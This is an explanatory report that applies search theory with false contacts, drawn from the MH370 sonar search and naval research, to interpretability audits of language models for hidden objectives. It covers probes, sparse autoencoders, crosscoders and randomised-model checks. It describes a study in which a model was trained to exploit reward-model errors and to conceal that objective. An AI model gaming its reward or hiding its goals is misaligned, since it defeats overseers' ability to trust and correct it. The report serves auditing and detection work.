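# Search theory with false targets, applied to interpretability findings

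## Searching with an instrument that raises false alarms

Search theory is the branch of applied mathematics concerned with how to spend limited effort looking for something whose location is uncertain. It began in the US Navy during the Second World War as a way of finding hostile submarines. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (2026) says that the needs of maritime search missions drove most of its later development. One part of the theory concerns instruments that respond to other things as well as the target, so that somebody has to spend effort checking each response. The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside an AI model for a goal that the model does not openly show.

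Malaysia Airlines flight 370 (MH370) disappeared on 8 March 2014, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) led the underwater search for it in the southern Indian Ocean. Ships towed sonar vehicles close to the sea floor, and analysts checked the images for anything that stood out from its surroundings. McCray's 2017 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Optimal Semi-Adaptive Search with False Targets*, describes such returns as "merely blips", with too little information to tell a wreck from a rock. Searchers often have to send down a second vehicle with lights and a camera to identify the object.

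The ships had covered more than 120,000 square kilometres by January 2017, when the governments involved suspended the search. The ATSB's final report, *The Operational Search for MH370* (2017), lists 661 objects that analysts had marked in the sonar images. They judged 618 unlikely to be related to the aircraft, 41 possibly related, and two of high interest. The searchers inspected 82 of the 661 more closely, and none was the aircraft. The two high-interest objects were a field of scattered rocks and the iron and coal remains of a wooden ship. The aircraft is still missing. *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families' hopes alive* (ABC News, 2026) reported in June that Malaysia had extended its contract with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity, and *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (Schuler, 2026) reported on 7 December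 that the company had resumed the search.

The ATSB inspected only 82 of the 661 objects because a remotely operated vehicle often needed around five hours at each site. At five hours each, 661 visits would take 3,305 hours, or about 138 days of work around the clock, not counting bad weather or sailing between sites. The ATSB therefore ranked the objects and inspected the promising ones in steps. Its fact sheet on sonar contacts, *MH370* (2015), describes making a closer sonar pass over a high-interest object, 35 to 50 metres above the sea floor, and then taking photographs from 8 to 10 metres only if that pass looked promising.

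### Contacts, and the two probabilities behind them

A *contact* is any response of a search instrument that might be the target, before anyone has investigated it. *Broad search*, the first stage, takes little effort and produces contacts. *Investigation*, the second stage, takes much more effort and determines whether a contact is the target. A contact that is not the target is a *false contact*, whether a rock or a flicker in the equipment caused it.

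The division into stages follows an older distinction between detecting an object and recognising it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996), the two seem to happen at once when the object is close and in plain view, but are separate steps in most real searches. Recognition need not take much effort, though. The International Ice Patrol looks for icebergs with an airborne radar that also picks up ships. Its operators work out each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps, which lets them tell ships from ice without sighting either.

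Two probabilities describe the instrument in broad search. The *detection probability* p is the chance that one look at the region holding the target yields a contact. The *false-alarm probability* q is the chance that one look at a region without the target yields one. An analyst who marks every bump on the sea floor as a contact has both a high p and a high q.

Both numbers can vary from place to place. The ATSB put its confidence of detecting the debris field above 95 per cent where the sonar data were good, at a nominal 70 per cent over difficult ground such as large rock fields, and at zero where there were gaps in the data. It had some evidence for these figures from towing a sonar vehicle four times over one of the shipwrecks it had found, at heights from 125 to 200 metres, to see whether the wreckage showed up. It gave no comparable figure for q. The count of contacts works out at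 roughly one per 180 square kilometres.

### The classical model

Classical search theory sets q to zero. It starts from a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each place where the target might be, and adds a law for how the chance of detection grows with effort. The usual law comes from random search, and the Coast Guard document derives it as follows. A searcher travels a path of length L through an area A, and detects the target whenever it lies within a strip of width W centred on the path. Cut the path into n short pieces and scatter them independently over the area. Each piece misses the target with probability 1 − WL/(nA), so all of them miss with that number raised to the power n, which approaches exp(−WL/A) as n grows. At speed V the path after t hours is Vt long. Writing λ for WV/A, the probability of having detected a target that is in the area is then

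1 − exp(−λt).

Here λ is the *detection rate*, the number of detections of the target per hour of broad search. When λt = 1, the searcher has swept enough ground to cover the area once if no strips had overlapped, and the probability of detection is 63 per cent. Doubling the effort raises it to only 86 per cent, because the path increasingly crosses ground already covered. A single look lasting s hours has detection probability p = 1 − exp(−λs). When a look finds nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the target is in the place searched and raises the probability that it is elsewhere.

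### Why most contacts are false when the target is rare

Now suppose q is slightly above zero. In an invented example, a single target is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 regions, and the instrument is good, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.02. Looking once at every region produces, on average, 0.9 contacts from the target and 999 × 0.02, or about 20, false contacts. The probability that a given contact is the target is therefore 0.9/20.9, or 4.3 per cent.

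The general formula, with π for the prior probability that a region holds the target, is

P(target given contact) = πp / (πp + (1 − π)q).

A contact multiplies the odds that the region holds the target by p/q, which here is 45. That is strong evidence by most standards, but the odds began at 1 to 999, so the probability rises to only 4.3 per cent. Raising p to 1 would lift it only to 4.8 per cent. Halving q to 0.01 would lift it to 8.3 per cent, and q would have to fall to about 0.0009, fewer than one false alarm in a thousand looks, for a contact to be as likely true as false. A higher p still matters because it means fewer searches that pass over the target without any response, which a lower q does not prevent. When the starting odds are this low, a long list of false contacts is no sign of a bad instrument, but each one still takes hours that the searcher could have spent on broad search.

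### How false contacts entered the theory

For a quarter of a century, theorists mostly left false contacts out of search planning. Dobbie (1974) reviewed their work in *Search Procedures in the Presence of False Contacts*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Most of the work on false targets was about how they would affect the results of an existing search plan, and a few papers dealt with how to handle contacts once they had occurred. Very few dealt with how to plan a search when the searcher knows in advance that false contacts will occur.

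Dobbie called a 1971 paper by Lawrence Stone and J. A. Stanshine the first serious attempt at a theory. They assumed that false contacts come from real objects, which the searcher can mark after identifying them and never needs to investigate again. They then wrote an equation for the expected time to find the target. In Dobbie's model, the searcher also stops at each contact and investigates until the object is identified. The search ends if the object is the target. Otherwise, the searcher records its position, marks it, perhaps with a buoy, and resumes the search.

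Dobbie thought in 1974 that the theory was good enough to start building practical plans on, but that this work had not received the attention it needed. *Optimal Discrete Search with Imperfect Specificity* (Kress, Lin and Szechtman, 2007) studied how to find a target hidden in one of several places as fast as possible. It started from solutions that allowed a searcher to miss the target but never to raise a false alarm (p below 1 and q equal to zero). The subject stayed small, and ten years later McCray found no recent equivalent to the methods that Stone and colleagues had published in the 1970s and still had to build on those.

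### Looking inside a model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) defines alignment *audits* as "systematic investigations into whether an AI is pursuing hidden objectives". A *hidden objective* is a goal or behaviour that an AI model has but does not openly show. To test whether such audits can work, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model. They taught the model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those errors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) notes that they also trained it specifically not to reveal this objective. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Like the ATSB's shipwreck, the planted objective is a known target,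 so the experimenters can see whether the instruments respond to it.

Some of those instruments measure what happens inside the model. A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that uses text to predict further text. Software first splits the text into words and parts of words and converts each into a list of numbers, which the network then transforms layer by layer. The intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. A large model produces thousands of them for each word at each layer. Anyone who runs the model on their own computers can record them all, but they are unlabeled, and a researcher learns almost nothing from reading them directly.

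A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To build a probe for deception, they collect texts in which the model deceives and others in which it is honest, record the activations on both, and fit weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for the first group and low for the second. The probe then scores new text, and any score above a threshold the researcher chooses is a contact. Lowering the threshold flags more deceptive text but also more text that isn't deceptive, so p and q rise together.

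Finding a *learned feature* does not require examples sorted in advance. Researchers train a second network, commonly a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of activations by adding up a few patterns from a large set. Each pattern is a direction in activation space, which is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. Researchers don't specify what the directions should mean. Afterwards, a person or another language model reads the passages in which a direction is most active and guesses a label for it, such as "flattery" or "keeping a secret". When a feature with a suspicious label is active where nothing obvious explains it, the auditor has a contact.

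| | Search of the sea floor | Audit of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The wreck | A hidden objective |
| Location | A stretch of sea floor | A layer, a learned feature, or a kind of prompt that brings the behaviour out |
| Instrument | Towed sonar | A probe, or a set of labelled features |
| Contact | An object that stands out in the image | A score above the threshold, or an active feature with a suspicious label |
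| Investigation | A closer sonar pass, then photographs | Reading the passages behind the contact, prompting the model for the behaviour, altering the activations and watching the output |
| Cost | Hours of ship and vehicle time | Hours of researchers' time, and computing |

The base-rate calculation applies directly to an audit if the 1,000 regions are 1,000 learned features and one of them reflects the hidden objective. It probably overstates the share of contacts that are real, because a model may have no hidden objective at all, whereas MH370 certainly lies somewhere, even if outside the area searched. If the auditor puts the chance that the objective exists at 10 per cent and keeps the other invented numbers, that share drops from 4.3 per cent to about 0.45 per cent, or one in 220. However, an objective may leave traces in several features at once, which would raise the share by giving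 the instrument more than one chance to respond.

The larger difference is in the second stage. A photograph of an anchor settles what the object is, but an auditor who has read the passages that activate a feature and prompted the model fifty times may still not know what the feature is, and two competent auditors may disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same subject, and criticizes the field for having no standard way to check its experiments. Much of the naval work assumes that investigation is conclusive, so its theory needs some adjustment before it applies to interpretability.

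Literature searches in December 2026 found no published use of false-target search theory on interpretability, so this report makes the application itself. The closest work addresses other parts of the problem. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. It directs the scan with a method from the bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payoffs. The classic bandit problem is also about dividing effort, but it doesn't separately count the effort of checking a false alarm. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) uses Bayesian inference to estimate which objective a language model is optimising and how uncertain that estimate is. This leaves open how an auditor should divide hours between looking for new contacts and investigating those already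 found.

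## What counts as a false contact, at sea and in a neural network

Dobbie sorted false contacts by their cause. Some come from real objects that the searcher cannot tell from the target without inspecting them closely. For a sonar operator hunting a submerged submarine, these include wrecks, sea mounts, whales and decoys, such as the cloud of bubbles a submarine makes by releasing chemicals into the water. Others come from noise, meaning fluctuations in the detection equipment or in the water that carries the sound, so there is no object to inspect.

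The difference between wrecks and noise matters when the searcher covers the same ground again. A wreck that the searcher has identified and marked doesn't need to be investigated again, but noise leaves nothing to mark and produces new contacts in other places on the next pass. The invented example from the previous section has about 20 false contacts per pass. If the same 20 wrecks cause all of them on every pass, the searcher investigates each wreck once, for a total of 20 investigations. If noise causes them, a searcher who investigates each contact as it appears makes about 100 investigations over five passes.

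Noise is easier to screen out than wrecks because a second look is often enough. If looks are independent, noise produces a contact twice in the same empty region with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, so we expect about 0.4 such regions among the 999 empty ones. The target responds twice with probability 0.81. Among regions that respond twice, the share holding the target is 0.81/1.21, or 67 per cent, compared with 4.3 per cent after one look. A second look doesn't help with wrecks, because all 20 respond again and the target's share is 0.81/20.81, or 3.9 per cent. Dobbie noted that a searcher who gets a contact can keep observing it instead of investigating at once. These figures show that waiting helps only if much of the clutter is noise.

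Some real objects fit the scheme less neatly. A whale swims away, so marking its position is no use. A decoy is a false contact but also evidence that a submarine was nearby. Dobbie treated false signals that depend on the target's presence as a separate problem.

### Three kinds of false contact in a model

A false target in a model is something the model has learned that is not the hidden objective. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" is active on novels whose characters lie to each other. It will be active on the next such novel too, and the auditor has to read the passages to find out that it concerns fiction.

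A noise contact is a pattern that appears in the sample by coincidence. An auditor might train a probe at each of 40 layers on 50 deceptive and 50 honest answers, get a high score at one layer, and then find that the same probe does no better than chance on 100 new answers.

Interpretability also needs a third kind of false contact, the method artefact, which is not on Dobbie's list. It comes from the analysis itself and returns on fresh data because the method makes the same error each time. The naval equivalent would be sonar software that drew a false echo at the same distance on every pass. Artefacts are hard to deal with because they reappear on a second look, as wrecks do, but investigation finds no object that would settle what they are.

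### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The most direct way to find artefacts is to analyse a network that cannot contain what the method is looking for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

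The 2025 paper repeats the exercise on BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through this network and checked whether any component of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive. Some components passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These were noise contacts, and the researchers did not expect them to survive a correction for the number of tests. But a probe on the same activations also beat chance in cross-validation, which scores a probe on examples held back from its training. The probe had found a real signal that did not come from training the network. This is probably because the words themselves indicate sentiment, and random layers still produce different activations for "wonderful" and "dreadful", which a probe can separate.

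To separate the two, the researchers trained the same probe on 100 copies of the network, each with new random weights, and counted how many did at least as well as the trained network. If k of B copies do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random copies at any layer. The probe's accuracy was therefore poor evidence that BERT had learned about sentiment. This does not prove that BERT learned nothing about it, since its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

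Other contacts passed the same test. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random copies. In Pythia-160M, a small open research model, a probe could partly predict the latitude and longitude of places from the vectors for their names before any layer had processed them (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect prediction). Passing those vectors through random layers reduced the figure to about 0.38. The probe did clearly better on the last layers of the trained model than on the random ones, so training had added some information about geography.

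Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and of several randomised versions of those models. They drew 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model describe each one, then use the description to judge which highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

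In many settings the scores for trained and random networks were similar, and in the largest model they overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network a new random vector every time a word occurred, and scores fell to about chance. Giving each word a consistent vector is therefore enough for the method to produce well-described features, even when the network has learned nothing, but the method does not produce them from just any input.

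Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small", even in the deeper layers. In the trained networks, deeper layers had more features that were active on many different words but still fitted one description. An auditor who relies on the score alone would miss this difference. A feature that is active on the word "secret" could get an excellent score in a random network that contains no hidden information and hasn't learned what a secret is.

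Defenders of autoencoders mostly accepted these measurements but disputed what followed from them. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, commenters blamed the automatic scoring, which favours single-word features because they are the easiest to describe. They quoted a test that Anthropic ran in 2023 on a one-layer network with random weights. The autoencoder trained on that network also produced many single-word features, but the researchers could not make much sense of the rest. One commenter pointed to a feature that tracks position in a text, and argued that an autoencoder trained on a random network would never contain it. Heap and colleagues concede much of this. They call the scores insufficient evidence, but do not claim that autoencoders fail to find what a trained model has learned.

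Evidence from board games supports the defence without relying on written descriptions. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports tests on models of chess and Othello, where researchers can compare features directly with the known state of the board. In these tests, autoencoders did substantially better on the trained models than on versions with random weights. Heap and colleagues reply that language is different. Many concepts in text appear rarely and come with their own rare words, so an autoencoder that looks for rare patterns will find meaningful ones in the text itself. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If they are right, the board-game result shows that autoencoders can recover what a model has learned, but an auditor working with text still has to check whether a particular feature reflects something the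 model learned.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. An autoencoder's encoder calculates how active each feature is on a given text, and its decoder contains the features' directions. They froze the decoder at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, the soft-frozen decoder, each direction could turn at most 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They trained these versions and ordinary autoencoders, each with 73,728 features, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

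The best randomised versions scored close to the ordinary autoencoder. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 on automatic descriptions, and 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, which checks, for example, whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it says Parisians speak. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. An auditor who searches all 73,728 features for one that separates deceptive from honest answers should therefore expect to find some that do so fairly well, whatever the model has learned.

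The near-tie is weaker than it looks, because the best scores came from different versions. The frozen decoder that scored 0.69 on classification scored only 0.55 on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder that scored 0.73 on editing scored 0.66 on classification. Across models and layers, the ordinary autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name implies, because its directions can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction that began at right angles. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a tighter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31, and the editing score fell only to 0.68. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

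Their experiment on artificial data shows more plainly how artefacts arise. They built activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four designs of autoencoder to recover them. When all the features were equally common, one widely used design, BatchTopK, accounted for about 67 per cent of the variation in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match among its learned ones. It had learned a different set of directions that rebuilt the data fairly well. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them the most common features. An auditor looking for a rarely active objective could therefore be searching a list that contains artefacts and lacks the feature that matters.

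### Features that only appear to be new

If fine-tuning put a hidden objective into a model, an obvious shortcut to finding it is to compare the model before and after fine-tuning and look only at what is new. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, and it gives each feature one direction per model. Researchers had assumed that fine-tuning added a feature if its direction for the earlier model had zero length.

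Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma 2 2B before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. The standard crosscoder produced 3,176 apparently new features, but most of them were not new. The mistake comes from the crosscoder's training penalty, which grows with the length of every direction to keep few features active. When a concept is present in the earlier model but weaker, shrinking its direction there to zero can reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder can also represent the concept in the earlier model with a combination of other features, which makes the original feature look exclusive to the chatbot.

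Their test takes the feature's direction in the chatbot, d, and finds the multiple β that best fits the earlier model's activations. If f(x) is the activity of the feature on text x and h(x) is the earlier model's activation, β minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − h(x)‖².

They repeat the calculation with the chatbot's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near zero means the feature is new, and a ratio near one means both models have it equally. They can tell which of the two errors occurred by applying the calculation separately to the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed.

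Minder and colleagues found similar effects in crosscoders that other researchers had trained independently, so training a second crosscoder in the standard way would have appeared to confirm the mistake. Changing the penalty helped. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, without penalising length, produced apparently new features that mostly passed the test. Minder and colleagues then added groups of features to the earlier model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chatbot. Over the first nine tokens (words or parts of words) they measured in each answer, the half of the features ranked most specific to the chatbot reduced the difference from its real output by 50 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the other half.

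This case supports the view that better methods will solve the problem of artefacts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the improvements so far are standard statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced one method at a time. Both views can be right, since the new penalty did repair the crosscoder, but only after somebody suspected that zero length might not mean absence.

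### Tests that separate the three kinds

No one test separates the target from all three kinds of false contact.

| Test | False contacts it exposes | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data | Noise contacts, whose scores fall to chance | False targets and artefacts, which recur |
| The same analysis on a randomised model | Artefacts that come from the input text, the architecture or the tool | False targets, and artefacts that arise only in trained models |
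| A second method | Artefacts peculiar to one tool | False targets, and errors that both methods make |
| An intervention on the activations | Features that have no effect on the output | False targets that affect the output, and effects that exist only because of the intervention |

Fresh data can also make a real contact look like noise, because a hidden objective may appear only on unusual prompts that the new sample lacks. The auditor should therefore draw the new sample from the same kind of text that produced the contact. But the new sample will then also contain any accidental pattern in that kind of text, which is one reason passing the test proves so little.

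Each form of randomisation tests a different explanation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) separate randomising the language model from randomising parts of the autoencoder, because the two check different sources of apparent meaning. An auditor can also randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels on the examples, or use a checkpoint from early in training. Many of these checks take little compute, and 20 randomised copies are enough to reach a p-value of 0.048. None of them would have exposed the crosscoder's error, because both models in that case were trained and contained the concepts.

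A successful intervention can still mislead researchers about how a model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from 2024 work by Makelov and colleagues, in which the edited direction had two components. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first to the second, which changed the model's answer by a route the model had not been using.

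An auditor can also mistake a real target for a false contact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network that copies its input X into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Switching off one node changes nothing, because the other still carries the signal. An auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Switching off both would show that together they determine the output, but in a large model the auditor does not know in advance which parts back each other up.

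### A feature that really represents deception

A feature can represent deception in a model that has no deceptive goal. Models probably do have such features, since a model needs some way to represent deceit in order to summarise a spy novel or warn somebody about a scam. The feature would recur on fresh data and be absent from a randomised model. A second method could also find it, and strengthening it might make the model's answers more deceptive. It could pass all four of these tests and still be a false target, like the wooden shipwreck that the MH370 searchers found while looking for the aircraft.

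Minder and colleagues found a feature of roughly this sort in the crosscoder with the repaired penalty. It is active when the user, rather than the model, states something false. An auditor looking for a lying model could easily mistake it for a real contact.

Whether such a contact is false depends on what the auditor wanted to establish. The model does represent deception, but it doesn't follow that the model has a deceptive objective. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists this mismatch between measurement and claim as a failure separate from statistical error. A more accurate detector would not help, because the detector already identifies the concept correctly.

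Comparing near misses can help, and Lamsiyah and colleagues count such comparisons among the stronger kinds of evidence for a feature's description. The auditor could compare the feature's activity when a character lies, when a user lies, when the model plays a liar on request, and when the model gives a false answer of its own accord. Activity in only the first three cases would point to a false target. However, testing the last case requires a prompt that makes the model deceive, and an auditor who already had one would hardly need the feature. Without such a prompt, the comparison cannot rule out that the model uses the same feature to read about deceit and to practise it.

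That weakens the main advantage of real objects in Dobbie's scheme, which is that the searcher can mark them and move on. A rock on the sea floor will not later turn out to be the aircraft, but a feature that is active on fiction today may be active in the model's own deception on an untried prompt. It is safer to mark the feature only for the kinds of text the auditor has examined. Even those marks may not last, because autoencoders are highly sensitive to their random starting values, which Korznikov and colleagues list as a known limitation. If the auditor trains a new autoencoder, the marked features may have no clear counterpart in it, and the auditor would then have to repeat some of the investigation.

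## How false contacts reduce the detection that an hour buys

An auditor who has to reinvestigate a feature they already dismissed loses hours that could have gone into new search. The resulting loss in detection depends on how often false contacts arise, how long each takes to investigate, and whether the same ones return.

The calculations below assume that searching stops during an investigation. Kronz (1971), in *Effects of the Response Process in Search Models with False Detections*, calls two processes coupled when one interrupts the other. Kronz also separates responses that take significant time from those that take practically none. The classical formula 1 − exp(−λt) covers only the second kind. Below, T is the total hours spent and s is the hours spent on broad search.

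### False contacts from noise

Suppose noise produces ν false contacts per hour of broad search, and each takes τ hours to investigate. An hour of broad search then brings ντ hours of investigation on average, so it uses up 1 + ντ hours in all. A searcher with T hours can therefore do about T/(1 + ντ) hours of broad search. Putting that figure into the classical formula gives a detection probability of about

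1 − exp(−λT/(1 + ντ)).

The curve has the same shape as before, but λ/(1 + ντ), the *effective search rate*, replaces λ.

In an invented example, λ = 0.02, so the target takes 50 hours of broad search to detect on average. Without false contacts, a 90 per cent chance of detection requires exp(−0.02T) = 0.1, or T = 115 hours. If ν = 0.4 and τ = 4, each hour of broad search adds 1.6 hours of investigation, and the total rises to 115 × 2.6 = 299 hours. The searcher spends 184 of those hours on about 46 false contacts.

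Faster scanning can save only part of the total time, because the same 46 false contacts still need investigating. Doubling the speed of the broad search doubles both λ and ν and cuts the total from 299 hours to 242. Even an instantaneous scan would leave 184 hours of work. Halving the investigation time instead, with the search at its original speed, would cut the total to 207 hours. This matters for audits, where computers do much of the scanning and researchers do much of the investigating.

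Separate investigators would shorten calendar time but not total labour. In the example, 0.4 contacts arrive per hour and each investigator clears 0.25, so one would fall behind by 0.15 contacts per hour but two could keep up.

*The Effect of False Contacts on the Probability of Detecting a Submarine* (Walsh, 1970) simulated this loss of time. Four helicopters had an hour to find a submarine among 250 false contacts, lowering their sonar at random points around its last known position. When the crews recognised every false contact at once, they found the submarine in 37.1 per cent of runs. When they never recognised one, a helicopter that detected a false contact tracked it for the rest of the hour, and the figure fell to 25.6 per cent, or to 16.2 per cent if a second helicopter joined each pursuit. An auditor who asks a colleague for a second opinion should likewise count both people's hours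 in τ.

### False contacts from lasting objects

Now suppose the false contacts come from N false targets, each as easy to detect as the real one, and the searcher marks each after investigating it. After s hours of broad search, each false target has turned up with probability 1 − exp(−λs), the same as the real target. The searcher has therefore investigated N(1 − exp(−λs)) of them on average, and the total time is

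s + Nτ(1 − exp(−λs)).

With N = 20, false contacts initially arrive at 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 per hour, as in the noise example. But by the time detection reaches 90 per cent, the searcher has investigated only 18 false targets, which takes 72 hours. The total is 187 hours instead of 299.

| Detection probability | No false contacts | Noise, ν = 0.4 | 20 marked objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 35 hours | 90 hours | 75 hours |
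| 90 per cent | 115 hours | 299 hours | 187 hours |
| 99 per cent | 230 hours | 599 hours | 309 hours |

Noise multiplies the search time by 2.6 at every detection level. Marked objects slightly more than double the time needed for 50 per cent detection but increase the time for 99 per cent by only about a third, because investigating all 20 takes at most 80 hours. Half of that work falls within the first 35 hours of broad search, so a searcher who judged the whole search by its first day could abandon it just before investigations began to take up less of the time.

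The same difference appears in the average time to detect the target, which is 50 hours without false contacts and 130 hours with noise. With marked objects it is 90 hours, because the searcher investigates ten false targets on average, since each is as likely to turn up before the real one as after it.

Marks save time here because the searcher's random path in the classical model often crosses ground already covered. If the searcher instead swept each place exactly once and detected everything in the strip, covering 90 per cent of the area would take 45 hours of broad search and produce 18 false contacts. The total would be 117 hours whether noise or objects caused the contacts. By the same reasoning, marks help an auditor who runs the same features on new text every week, but not one who goes through a list of features once.

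Noise is worse than lasting objects only if it takes as long to investigate. If a check on fresh data dismissed each noise contact in half an hour, 90 per cent detection would take 138 hours, fewer than the 187 for marked objects. An audit will probably produce both kinds, and their costs add up:

s(1 + ντ) + Nτ(1 − exp(−λs)).

With ν = 0.2, N = 10 and τ = 4 again, the initial rate of false contacts is still 0.4 per hour, and 90 per cent detection takes 243 hours. An auditor who recognises a method artefact can mark it as a searcher would mark an object. If the artefact reappears under a different label each time someone trains a new autoencoder, it adds to ν instead and takes much longer to dismiss than ordinary noise.

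### Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both λ and ν. If the false contacts are noise, the best threshold has the highest effective search rate, λ/(1 + ντ), however many hours are available. The table gives this rate for three invented settings.

| Setting | Detections per hour (λ) | False contacts per hour (ν) | Effective rate, τ = 2 | Effective rate, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
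| Loose | 0.9 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Middle | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Strict | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The loose setting is best if an investigation takes less than about 11 minutes, the middle setting if it takes between 11 minutes and about three and a half hours, and the strict setting if it takes longer. A team that finds a quicker way to investigate contacts should therefore lower its threshold, even though the detector is the same. If the threshold can vary continuously, lowering it helps as long as λ rises by a larger percentage than 1 + ντ does.

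With lasting objects, the best threshold also depends on how long the search will last. Suppose a stricter setting halves λ from 0.02 to 0.01 but reduces the number of false targets it can detect from 20 to 5, with τ = 4. The stricter setting is faster for reaching any detection probability up to about 31 per cent. Beyond that the looser setting is faster, because the stricter one can save at most 60 hours of investigation (15 fewer false targets at four hours each), while the extra broad search it needs keeps growing with the detection probability required.

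*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) studies a harsher case, in which one false alarm ends the search. An airborne weapon passes over one target and an average of 25 false targets, and attacks the first object that its sensor classifies as the target. With the best fixed threshold, the sensor recognises the target in 72 per cent of encounters, and the weapon has a 54 per cent chance of attacking the target and a 32 per cent chance of attacking something else. By the paper's formula, if the sensor accepted everything, the weapon would attack the target only 4 per cent of the time.

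They also let the threshold change during the flight. The best plan began strict and became looser, because a false attack near the end wastes less of the remaining search. This improved the result by at most 3.4 per cent, and they question whether that is worth the added complexity. An auditor has even less reason to loosen the threshold near a deadline, because they cannot fully investigate a contact that arrives with less than τ hours left.

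If a hidden objective scores just below a strict threshold on the auditor's texts, running the probe on them again will never detect it, because a fixed probe gives the same activations the same score every time. The effective rate does not capture this risk. The formulas treat each look as a new chance to detect the target, so a lower λ only means a longer search. In that case the auditor needs different texts or a lower threshold, and should take λ and ν from measured rates for that probe on similar material.

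### A ceiling that more hours do not lift

So far we have assumed that a searcher who investigates the target always recognises it. Let v, the *verification sensitivity*, be the probability that they do. Suppose that a searcher who mistakes the target for a false target marks it and never returns. The probability of finding the target is then v times the probability of detecting it, so it can never exceed v.

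In the example with 20 marked objects, a verification sensitivity of 0.95 raises the time needed for a 90 per cent chance of success from 187 hours to 223. At 0.8, the chance of success can't exceed 80 per cent however long the search lasts, because the searcher fails to recognise the target and marks it in the other 20 per cent of searches.

The marks that save time also create the ceiling, because a searcher who wrongly dismisses the target won't investigate it again. If the searcher kept no marks and each investigation were independent, the searcher could find the target again after dismissing it. The detection rate would fall from λ to vλ, which would slow the search but impose no ceiling. Walsh's helicopter crews had an 80 per cent chance of classifying the submarine correctly, and after a mistake they could sometimes evaluate it again before moving on. Investigations of a model are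 less likely to be independent. An auditor who has decided that a feature concerns fiction will probably read the next passages with that explanation in mind.

As long as the records survive, someone else can re-examine dismissed contacts without repeating the broad search. According to Geoscience Australia's *MH370 Data Review* (2022), the ATSB requested a review in January 2022 of existing sonar data within about 74 kilometres of a crash site that the engineer Richard Godfrey had proposed for MH370. An auditor can make the same kind of review possible by keeping the activations and the reasons for each dismissal.

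### Contacts and hours in the search for MH370

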